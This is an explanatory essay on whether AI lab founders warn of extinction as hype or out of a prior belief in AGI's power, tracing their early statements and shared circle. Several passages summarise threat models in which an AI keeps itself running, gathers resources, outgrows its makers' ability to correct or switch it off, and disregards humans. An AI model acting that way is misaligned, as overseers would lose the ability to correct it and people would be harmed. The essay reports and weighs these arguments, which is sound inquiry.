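# Belief in AGI's power as a common cause of founding AI labs and warning of catastrophe

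## Why would people who fear AI start companies to build it?

Several founders of the leading artificial intelligence companies have also said publicly that AI could kill everyone. The best-known occasion was 30 May 2023, when scientists, executives and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it while running companies at the forefront of AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists executives from Microsoft and Google among the signatories and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

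Companies do not usually warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a report that its F-150 pickups might soon burst into flames, and adding that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed.

These companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. They expect it to lead to systems far beyond human ability. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the usual argument that such systems could cause catastrophe. Nobody knows how to specify what goals such a system should have, and a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources. If it can also improve itself until it is smarter than its makers, they may be unable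 to correct it or switch it off.

The founders' ambition and alarm both stem from the power belief, which is the belief that AGI is near and will transform the world, for good or ill. There are two main explanations for why the founders warn of catastrophe. The hype explanation is that the warnings bring them money, status or favourable rules. The common-cause explanation is that the power belief leads people both to found AI labs and to warn about what the labs may produce.

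### The warning as a sales pitch

Critics of the industry use the word "criti-hype" for alarm that doubles as promotion. Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech introduced it in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating "Impossible AI" such as emotion recognition, defines it as criticism that depends on hype about a technology and adds to that hype. The paper criticizes those who take a company's boasts at face value but present the technology as terrible instead of miraculous. Neither the company nor the critic has to be lying. More recently, writers have applied the word to the companies themselves. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses it for hyperbolic self-criticism that advertises the power of the speaker's own technology. A product's maker may gain much more from exaggerating its power than an outside critic would.

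Several essays of this kind appeared in September and October 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning of extinction. Marx (2026) is the bluntest, arguing in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that tales of rogue AI win press coverage and impress investors, and that the companies are poor guides to where their technology is heading. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepts that Anthropic's alarmed researchers are sincere but objects that their fear works as a sales pitch. If a careless rival might otherwise build the dangerous machine first, the danger becomes the reason to fund a careful company to build it. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions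 are dangerous because they are brilliant, and that these men now seem to believe it.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the version of the marketing argument that seems hardest to answer. AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative, so its makers must persuade investors and customers that they are buying something without precedent. A machine powerful enough to end civilisation could presumably also do routine office work. Coxon had insisted that "This is not a marketing stunt". Serazio answers that a warning can be both alarm and advertisement, and that this one is part of the sales pitch "intentional or not".

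In this version of the hype explanation, people who believe their warnings of catastrophe can keep repeating them because the warnings do business little harm and some good. In another industry, a lawyer or an investor would have told them to stop. The explanation doesn't require cynicism or coordination, so showing that the speakers are honest doesn't refute it.

### What the warnings might buy

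Writers who accept the hype explanation disagree about how the hype benefits the companies. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists the benefits suggested by then: publicity for the technology's sophistication, investment, influence over regulation, and relief from awkward questions about issues such as copyright and surveillance. Some of these suggestions have better evidence than others.

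Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise, and that it also explains much of the new worry about AI. The idea that such talk attracts investment fits the early years better. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they suspect that around 2015 a talented executive could raise a few tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a world-ending issue in front of funders who sincerely thought it was one. This is a guess by people hostile to the labs, but they were in the same small circle at the time. They also think superintelligent AI would kill everyone, so they have no wish to make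 the danger look invented.

The regulation variant has supporters on the left and the right, but they do not all describe the same scheme. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an effective oligopoly. Rules that burden newcomers would help preserve the oligopoly. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, goes further. He suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) agrees that AI needs regulating and objects only to leaving the job to Anthropic and OpenAI.

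*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues instead that AI companies warn of extinction to escape regulation. In September 2023 the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction framing and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Companies could be both seeking regulation and trying to escape it if they want rules for hypothetical future systems and none for the products they sell today. But in 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety requirements. Kayser-Bril's account would predict this opposition, which is awkward for the view that the warnings were a bid for regulation.

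Kayser-Bril also gives the fullest statement of the distraction variant, comparing AI executives to tobacco executives. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to call for more research to keep the existing evidence in doubt, a defence that other industries later copied. According to Kayser-Bril, AI executives instead talk about the end of civilisation, which makes discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information look small by comparison.

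Swoboda and colleagues broke this argument into premises and judged it largely unsupported. Politicians were still attending to present harms. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. But this finding about effects doesn't rule out the hype explanation, which is about motives, since an executive could hope to distract legislators and fail. Their point that frightened policymakers may regulate more is relevant to motive, because it makes frightening them a risky way to avoid regulation.

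### One belief behind the company and the warning

The journalist Garrison Lovely gave the rival account in The Obsolete Newsletter in December 2024. Lovely wrote that the people leading the race to general AI had long cared about the technology and had expected it to be a huge deal, with "nearly boundless upside and downside". On this view, the warnings need no special explanation, because someone who expects a technology to remake the world will probably want to help build it and will probably also worry about it.

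Lovely's main argument against the hype explanation is that if extinction talk served the technology industry, the heads of its largest firms ought to have joined in. At the time, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Lovely reviewed their leaders' statements and found that Elon Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm who had stated outright that AI might end humanity. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven.

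This is suggestive but weaker than it first appears, because Amazon and Nvidia had large established businesses that a public scare might damage, while a young lab was asking for billions on the strength of a future product. Satya Nadella of Microsoft may be the more telling case. He said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". He had a very large stake in AI but, judging by that remark, did not share the belief in AGI's power, and he did not warn of extinction.

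The AI researcher David Krueger gave a similar account to a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca. He called the claim that warnings about AI are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades, well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thought that mostly they can see they are a few years from building something that scares them and want somebody to step in and defuse the race.

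Katja Grace, who has worked on AI risk since about 2009, published *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet in 2026. An anonymous commenter noted that the leaders of all three big labs seem at least somewhat drawn to the subject of risk, and attributed this partly to selection effects, because anyone who thinks AI will be a really big deal is more likely to found a company around it. A selection effect is a pattern in a group that comes from who joins it, not from how membership changes them. Even if running a lab had no influence on anyone's opinions, lab founders would still worry about AI more than other executives do, because few people would have started such a company without believing that AI would be very powerful.

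The same commenter also says that people seldom hold beliefs that are really bad for their finances, so the fact that all three lab heads discuss the risk suggests that doing so hurts them less financially than one might think. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who fully grasped the danger did not start AI companies, and that those who did start them were the ones able to convince themselves it would turn out fine. If they are right, the founders as a group are more impressed by AI than the general public is, but less afraid of it than the people who first warned them about it.

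### Sincere, strategic, or both

A warning about AI can be both sincere and strategic, although the word "hype" suggests that a speaker either believes a warning or is using it. A warning is sincere if the speaker believes it. It is strategic if the speaker would drop or soften it once it no longer served their stake, meaning whatever they stand to gain or lose from an AI company's success, such as shares, salary, position or influence. The same warning can meet both definitions because what someone believes now does not determine what they would do if their incentives changed.

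Altman may be a real example. Early in 2015, before OpenAI existed, he described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. A reader replying to Lovely suggested that Altman had talked up extinction to win funding and support, then talked it down once dropping safety became more profitable. Lovely largely agreed that this could have happened, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015. If both guesses are right, the warning was both sincere and strategic. Lovely also suggests that Altman and others may have changed their minds as they watched the technology develop, in which case their softer tone isn't evidence of strategy.

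A warning can also benefit a company when the speaker has no strategic motive. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to deliver his. If Serazio is right, the warning still worked as advertising for Anthropic, but that is evidence about the market for AI and very little evidence of Coxon's motives.

### Invented, used, and true

People arguing about hype often confuse three questions: who came up with the idea of AI catastrophe, who uses it now, and whether it is correct.

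The fear of AI is older than DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so their founders did not invent it. In 2009, when Grace went to stay with the people who worried about AI, there were about twenty of them in the southern San Francisco Bay Area. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Some of the founders' critics concede that the idea did not start with them. The subheadline of Ball's essay describes the threat as a story imposed by the AI industry itself, but the essay also mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's many warnings, and neither man ran an AI company.

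Another of Grace's readers wrote that the fear of AI was obviously not "invented" to promote companies, but as to whether anyone is "using" it for that, "I can't immediately say no!" Defenders of the labs sometimes overlook this distinction. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke argues that people who have spelled out the same fears for more than two decades, including years when they sounded like pure science fiction, deserve to be treated as sincere. That seems fair to Yudkowsky, who was publishing on the subject by 2008. But Goedecke treats "AI researcher", "AI safetyist" and "rationalist" as rough synonyms, and so credits one group with a reputation that another earned. The fact that bloggers and philosophers have long been worried does not show what a chief executive believes while raising money.

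Whether the idea is true is a separate question from whether founders sincerely believe it, since a cynic can repeat a correct warning and an honest person can be badly wrong. Seymour's argument that a language model has no goals of its own, any more than a thermostat does, is about the danger itself, and the founders' motives don't affect its strength. People's answers to the two questions do tend to go together, because those who think the risk is nonsense have an obvious reason to look for some other motive behind the warnings. But Goedecke defends the sincerity of the worried while finding their scenario too silly to believe. Yudkowsky and Soares are about as sure of the danger as anyone, yet they suspect that many of the executives who warn of it do not believe it at any deep level.

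## Did the founders hold these beliefs before they had companies?

If belief in AGI's power is the common cause of founding AI labs and warning of catastrophe, the founders must have held that belief before they had labs. If they adopted it only after taking investors' money, the hype explanation would fit much better. Most of the founders left dated public statements that anyone can check. But some of them already had money or a job in AI when they made those statements, and few stated the whole belief at once. A person can think AGI will be immensely powerful without thinking it is near, and can think both without being afraid of it.

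### Legg and Hassabis before DeepMind

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, has the earliest and clearest record. In 2008 he finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence at the University of Lugano, and in its last chapter he asked whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He repeated I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. Legg thought that such a machine would have almost absolute power, and that it could bring either unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He did not claim that it was near, but he argued that even a small chance of its arrival in the foreseeable future was a reason to prepare, because it would be too late to think the matter through once its arrival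 looked likely.

Legg had little to gain by writing this. He described the subject as almost taboo among researchers, who mostly thought it belonged in science fiction. He won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian arm of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the small non-profit where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked, but that is hardly enough to motivate a doctorate. He then became a postdoctoral researcher at University College London and kept raising the question. Upcoming's *Machine Super Intelligence*, a notice for one of his public talks, lists among its topics whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, by the philosopher Émile P. Torres in Truthdig, quotes another talk from the year before DeepMind's founding, in which Legg said that nobody he had asked expected to have a practical theory of safe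 AI within about ten years. "We have no idea how to solve this problem," he said.

Legg made his most quoted remark in 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, so it doesn't count as a statement from before the company. As Torres recounts in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He was answering questions for LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had created. In the same interview, he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction soon after reaching that level, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate.

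Legg had a stake in DeepMind by then, but it seems unlikely that he was using the interview to promote it, since the interviewer introduced him by his thesis and his prize and did not mention the company. One of his answers did suit his new position. He doubted that anyone could work out how to make AI safe before understanding how it would work, which is a convenient view for someone building it. But he had also spent years on the abstract theory of such machines, and may simply have learned how few questions that theory could settle.

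Hassabis's early ambition to build AGI is easy to document, but any fear of it is harder to establish. In August 2010 he told an interviewer for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* that he had turned from game AI to AGI in 2005. He took a PhD in neuroscience because he thought it would be crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint. In the same month as the interview, he spoke at a conference in San Francisco. According to an account published by the Society of Petroleum Engineers, he stalled just before the word "AGI", as though he had only then noticed how grand his ambition sounded. These statements about how to build AGI show that he believed in its power years before he had a company, but they leave open how much it worried him.

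Time reports that Legg often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it might pose, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future. DeepMind's staff, like its founders, may therefore have been self-selected for taking these ideas seriously, since anyone who found them absurd could take a job elsewhere.

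### Musk and Altman before OpenAI

Elon Musk began warning about AI more than a year before he and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. On 3 August 2014 he recommended Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". In another tweet, he hoped that humans were not just the "boot loader" for digital superintelligence, meaning the small program that starts up a larger one (Oxford Martin School, *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*). That October he told a symposium at MIT that AI might be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind (Kedmey, 2014, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*). He compared developing AI to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water wrongly believes he can control the demon he summons.

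Musk had already invested in Vicarious, a San Francisco start-up that hoped to match human vision, language and motor control, as International Business Times' *Elon Musk* pointed out when it reported his August tweet. That investment may have given him a reason to exaggerate AI's power, but his fortune came from Tesla and SpaceX, which had no obvious use for public fear of AI. He was also donating money because of such fears. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records his $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute for research on the risks. That was a large sum at a time when, according to the same review, two of the field's main research institutes had annual budgets of about $1 million each.

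Altman set out more of an argument than Musk did. His 2015 blog post *Technology predictions* listed confident experts who had been wrong about flight, X-rays and nuclear energy. The list ended with the view that superhuman machine intelligence is "prima facie ridiculous", which he attributed to "Many otherwise smart people, 2015".

In February of that year he had published the two posts that contain his line about the greatest threat to humanity. He thought a superhuman machine could kill everyone without being malicious. It might pursue some other goal and use up what people need to live, much as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria ill. As a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

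In the second post, Altman wanted governments to create a new agency, monitor companies' progress and require safeguards, such as developing advanced systems only on computers cut off from any network. He expected some of these measures to fail. He could imagine a very good outcome, in which the machine solved many of humanity's problems, but he did not consider it the default. He was much less definite about timing, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably still decades away" in one post and writing in the other that researchers could be completely off track or could be one algorithm away. In early 2015, then, Altman publicly held the parts of the belief about power and danger but was unsure how near the technology was.

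A commenter on *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, a LessWrong page that reprints the posts, considers them an honest record because Altman wrote them before he had a financial or reputational stake in AGI. That seems mostly right. Altman ran Y Combinator, which took small stakes in many start-ups, and he had no AI lab. But he also hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he proposed generous funding for groups that followed the rules. Ten months later he had a lab with a mission to benefit humanity. He may have written those lines to help a future lab of his own, or he may have held an ordinary opinion and later acted on it.

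Altman's other famous remark, from June 2015, is weaker evidence. By that month he and Musk were already discussing a possible AI lab by email, so the remark is less disinterested than the February posts. According to Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm says we're in a "mega-bubble"*, Altman said on stage at an Airbnb conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He was not only joking, since he also said that if he were President Obama he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, noted that $100 billion was about ten thousand times the size of the Future of Life Institute's own grant programme.

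### Amodei before Anthropic

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Whether Amodei was afraid before he had a stake depends on which company one counts. Altman thanked him ("especially Dario") for reading drafts of the two posts, so he was thinking about the subject by February 2015. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that they spoke to Amodei before he joined OpenAI and advised him against his push to make AI systems ever larger. If their recollection is accurate, Amodei heard the case against his work before he had done most of it.

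Amodei's clearest early statement dates from a 2017 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement. He described a range of bad outcomes from AGI. The most extreme was that it could destroy humanity, and he saw no reason in principle why that couldn't happen. He called this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to take seriously. The interview took place four years before Anthropic was founded, so he held the belief before he had a company, but OpenAI was paying his salary and he already had a stake in the industry. His cautious wording counts slightly in his favour, since someone trying to sell AI through fear would presumably have chosen a stronger phrase than "tail risk".

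There is more early evidence that Anthropic's other founders cared about AI safety in general than that they feared extinction. Chris Olah, for example, was a lead author, with Amodei, of a 2016 paper on accidents in AI systems, but its running example is a cleaning robot that knocks things over.

In a 2019 remark quoted by Truthdig, Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, said that humans love animals but do not ask their permission before building a highway, and that by default AGI would probably treat people the same way. He had been at OpenAI for four years by then, so the remark, though it may well be sincere, cannot show what he thought before he joined.

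### A small circle with money

These people came to fear AI while in contact with one another. Yudkowsky started a mailing list about superintelligence in 2001, and Legg posted on it. In 2006 Yudkowsky, the engineer Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the promise and danger of AGI. Hassabis and Legg both spoke there in August 2010.

Hassabis and Legg also went to the Summit to look for money. Mallaby (2026) had unusual access to Hassabis for *The Infinity Machine*, which tells the story of DeepMind. According to a *Book Review* on the Substack newsletter Millicosm, Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced both to Thiel. Salon puts Thiel's investment at $1.85 million. Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, on LessWrong, says that he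 liked DeepMind partly because backing it was so contrarian, and that by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a better example of someone who fears AGI and has funded companies trying to build it. In a conversation recorded by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), he said that the Singularity Institute was the first group to draw his attention to the problem of making AI friendly. He invested in DeepMind that same year, and a decade later he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. He now calls AGI by far the biggest risk of the century.

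Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the argument to readers outside this circle in 2014. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes it as a dense book that became a best-seller, and summarises its claim that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. Musk recommended the book in August 2014, and the following February Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Altman has also credited Yudkowsky, writing in 2023 that he had interested many of them in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who regards all this as a disaster, but the claim about DeepMind matches Mallaby's account.

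Katja Grace, who never ran a lab, describes the circle from the inside in a chronology on worldspiritsockpuppet. In 2008, wondering how best to use her life, she wrote to Yudkowsky to ask him to explain more clearly why he worried about AI. After a few months of arguing with his circle in 2009, she was still not very convinced. By 2014 she had joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Most people around her believed the danger was at least a decade away, and they disagreed about whether it was futile to start so early. She studied the physicist Leó Szilárd, who had worried about nuclear weapons before they existed, to see whether early effort had ever helped. In 2016 she led a survey of AI experts, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Her entry for 2017 is the first in which some people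 around her say that AGI will come within several years.

Grace chose the events on her list to refute the idea that chief executives invented AI risk. But conferences and surveys leave records, and her dates fit the founders' own statements. They also show that the circle believed in AGI's power years before it believed AGI was close. Hassabis has since said that he and his colleagues thought of DeepMind in 2010 as a twenty-year project. That was soon enough for them to start a company, but recent warnings are much more urgent.

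Legg, Musk, Altman and Amodei all voiced fear of AI before they founded their labs, and Legg did so again soon after. But they belonged to overlapping circles, and both Legg's company and Amodei's took Tallinn's money, so their agreement is weaker evidence that AI is dangerous than four independent opinions would be. Their shared background doesn't make them less sincere, since most people get their sincere beliefs from friends and books.

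The need for money gives more reason to doubt the founders' sincerity. In 2010, talk of superintelligence would have embarrassed a start-up in most settings, but at the Singularity Summit it could help raise funds, so even a statement made before a company was founded may have had some strategic value. This objection is strongest for remarks made in front of investors and hardly applies to Legg's thesis, which he wrote two years before he had a company for them to fund.

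### Believers who did not warn, and believers who did not build

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, seems to have believed in AGI's power without fearing it. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Musk's testimony in a lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026. Musk said that Page predicted at a meeting in 2015 that AI would bring utopia. According to Musk, when he worried about the risks, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that insult.

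Musk's word alone would be weak evidence, because he was asking for more than $150 billion in damages and his story presents him as the man who cared about humanity. But other accounts of Page's private conversations are similar. In these, Page reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense" and called superintelligent AI "just the next step in evolution".

If these reports are right, Page expected AI to become powerful enough to replace people, and he did not mind. Google bought DeepMind under his leadership in 2014, so he acted on that belief by building AI. Believing that AI will be powerful can therefore lead someone to build it without leading them to warn about it. To warn, a person must also think that the end of humanity would be a loss, which nearly everyone does but Page reportedly did not. A simple version of the common-cause explanation omits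 this second belief.

Other people also believed in AGI's power and feared it, but thought that nobody should start a lab. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they told Altman and Musk, before OpenAI existed, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. Days after the company was announced, *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) attacked its plan to spread AI as widely as possible. The post appeared on Slate Star Codex, a blog that many in Yudkowsky's circle read. It opens with a fable in which the world's elites, pleased that no country can monopolise a cheap atomic device, send every household instructions for building it. Anyone who assembles the device wrongly destroys half the planet, and within a week both halves are destroyed. So OpenAI's founders were not following the agreed view of the people who had taught them to fear AGI.

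### The critics' version of a common cause

Some of the industry's harshest critics also think that one set of ideas produced both the companies and the warnings. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres named it the "TESCREAL bundle", after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Many members of these overlapping movements hope that technology will transform human beings or fill the universe with their descendants. In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres trace the movements' ideals to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think these ideals explain why people treat AGI as an obvious goal and talk about making it "safe" without asking whether anyone should build it. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao describes OpenAI's optimists and pessimists as sharing a nearly religious faith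 that AGI was coming, although they expected opposite futures.

Torres makes the strongest causal claim, arguing in Salon that there would probably be no race to build AGI without the people who warn of doom. The introductions and investments of 2010 and 2011 give this some support, as does Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky. But Hassabis had been set on AGI since 2005, and Legg had written a thesis about it. They might have found another investor or gone to work on it at Google. It seems safer to say that the circle made the race start earlier and decided who would be in it.

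Defenders of these movements reply that the acronym groups together people who disagree about a great deal. For example, both sides of the quarrel over OpenAI belonged to the supposed bundle. Torres could answer that Yudkowsky made AGI famous, whatever he advised people to do about it. That is a fair point about influence, but it is less convincing as evidence of a single ideology. Another reply is that a belief's origins do not make it false, and that Good had made the central argument by 1965, decades before anyone discussed it on a mailing list.

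The critics' account and the friendlier one make almost the same prediction about the founders' sincerity, because in both the founders mean what they say. The accounts differ on whether the founders' belief is an estimate or a creed. An estimate should change with the evidence, and to some extent the circle's did. Grace recalls that when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, people around her began to expect AGI sooner. Legg is harder to classify. At the end of 2011 he announced that he was once again keeping his forecast for human-level AI, which centred on the late 2020s. He could have done so because he was a believer who ignored the evidence or because he was a forecaster who thought events were on schedule.

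Torres does not think the public needs to settle whether the founders believe what they say. In Truthdig, Torres imagines a neighbour who says his home chemistry experiment might cure cancer or level the building. Torres argues that a sensible person would call the police without first working out whether he was lying.

### Old beliefs and new warnings

The early statements confirm that lab leaders did not make up the fear of AI to sell a product, but they do not show why lab leaders voice it now. A reader of Grace's post on worldspiritsockpuppet suggested that executives might never have picked extinction as a theme given a free choice, but the idea was already in circulation, and it is hard to promise superintelligence without mentioning risk. The reader added that such talk may help the companies hire researchers who worry about safety. On this account, executives could have been sincerely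 afraid in the past and still bring up that fear now for business reasons.

Altman ran the company that had released ChatGPT when he signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but he had made the same claim in writing eight years earlier, before he had an AI company. Early writing can't settle a founder's later motives, however. Legg's 2008 thesis doesn't show whether his later warnings came from conviction alone or also from financial interest. Nor does an old statement show that a founder still believes it, and both Altman and Amodei had become noticeably more optimistic in public by 2024.

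## How does the same belief lead someone to fear AGI and to build it?

In February 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and that December he co-founded a company to build it. The two acts fit together if he accepted an argument that he had put to Musk by email in May, and that people at AI labs have repeated in various forms ever since:

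1. AGI is possible and may be near.
2. If we don't build it, someone else will.
3. Who builds it will affect how it turns out.
4. We would be safer than the others.

So we should build it.

The power belief includes the claim that AGI is possible and near. It also gives some support to the claim that someone else will build it, since a machine that could do nearly all intellectual work would bring its owner enormous wealth and power. But someone else will build it only if governments cannot or will not stop everyone. In his testimony on openparliament.ca, Krueger said that the company leaders generally don't believe anyone can defuse the race, and that they are mistaken. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and the energy to run them, so he thinks governments could slow the race by controlling the chips. Someone could therefore share the founders' view of AGI's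 power and still reject the idea that AGI is inevitable.

The claim that it matters who builds AGI also requires more than the belief that AGI will be powerful. Goedecke describes the "hard takeoff" theory, which is popular among people who worry about AI. On this theory, the self-improvement that I. J. Good described in 1965 would happen so fast that the first lab to match human intelligence would soon have AI far beyond it and could stop every other lab from catching up. If that AI shared human values, it might protect humanity from all later ones. But it matters who wins only if a careful lab is more likely than a careless one to produce a safe machine. Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that no lab has any idea how to do this. Someone who doesn't mind AI replacing people, as Page reportedly did not, has no safety reason to care who wins.

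A founder who believes their lab would handle AGI more safely than its rivals must have a high opinion of the lab, because AGI's power doesn't imply that any particular group would be safer with it.

### The argument in the companies' own words

When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding, it wrote that human-level AI could benefit society enormously, and could damage it just as much "if built or used incorrectly". It concluded that the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. OpenAI gave its non-profit status as a reason to trust it with this role, since it had no shareholders to satisfy.

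In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence what AGI does to society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also drew the unusual conclusion that a lab building AGI for the sake of safety should give way to a safer lab that is ahead of it. OpenAI therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. It suggested that the promise would typically take effect when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

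In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that because the upside of AGI is so great, it did not think it "possible or desirable" for society to stop AGI's development forever. This is an odd argument for inevitability, since a great upside is a reason not to want to stop AGI but shows much less about whether anyone could. In the same document, OpenAI promised to act as if the risks were existential, while hoping that people who consider them fictitious are right.

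Anthropic's version gives more weight to research. The company wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it was founded because AI's impact might rival that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and "we aren't confident it will go well". It argued that safety researchers need the most advanced models because the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. It added that if such models are very dangerous, only someone who has one can produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic admitted that its research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. It said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only after the gap between Claude and other companies' public models had narrowed.

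*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document guiding Claude's training, gives a shorter version of the same reasoning. It calls Anthropic's decision to build a technology the company considers potentially among the most dangerous in history "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused labs at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety. The document also describes commercial success as central to the mission, because it pays for research and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. Anthropic and OpenAI both needed a reason to think they would be safer than other developers, and both found one in how they raised money. But OpenAI had made nearly the opposite case in 2015, when it offered its freedom from commercial pressure as the reason to trust it.

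OpenAI's reasoning has since changed. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) worries mainly that a few companies might control superintelligence, and proposes giving it to as many people as possible. He expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems before going further. But the new principles do not mention stepping aside for a safer project, as Euronews pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026).

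### What founding a lab does to the risk

How much founding a lab seems to reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on the founder's opinion of the lab. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if other companies lead the race to AGI. (If Anyone Builds It records that Amodei has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25%.) A would-be founder thinks the chance would be only 17% if their own lab led, and that the lab has a 10% chance of leading. If they found it, the overall risk is 90% of 20 plus 10% of 17, or 19.7%, which is a reduction of 0.3 percentage points.

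If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, lowering its probability by even 0.3 percentage points would save 24 million lives on average, and a sincere person might well give up a career to do that.

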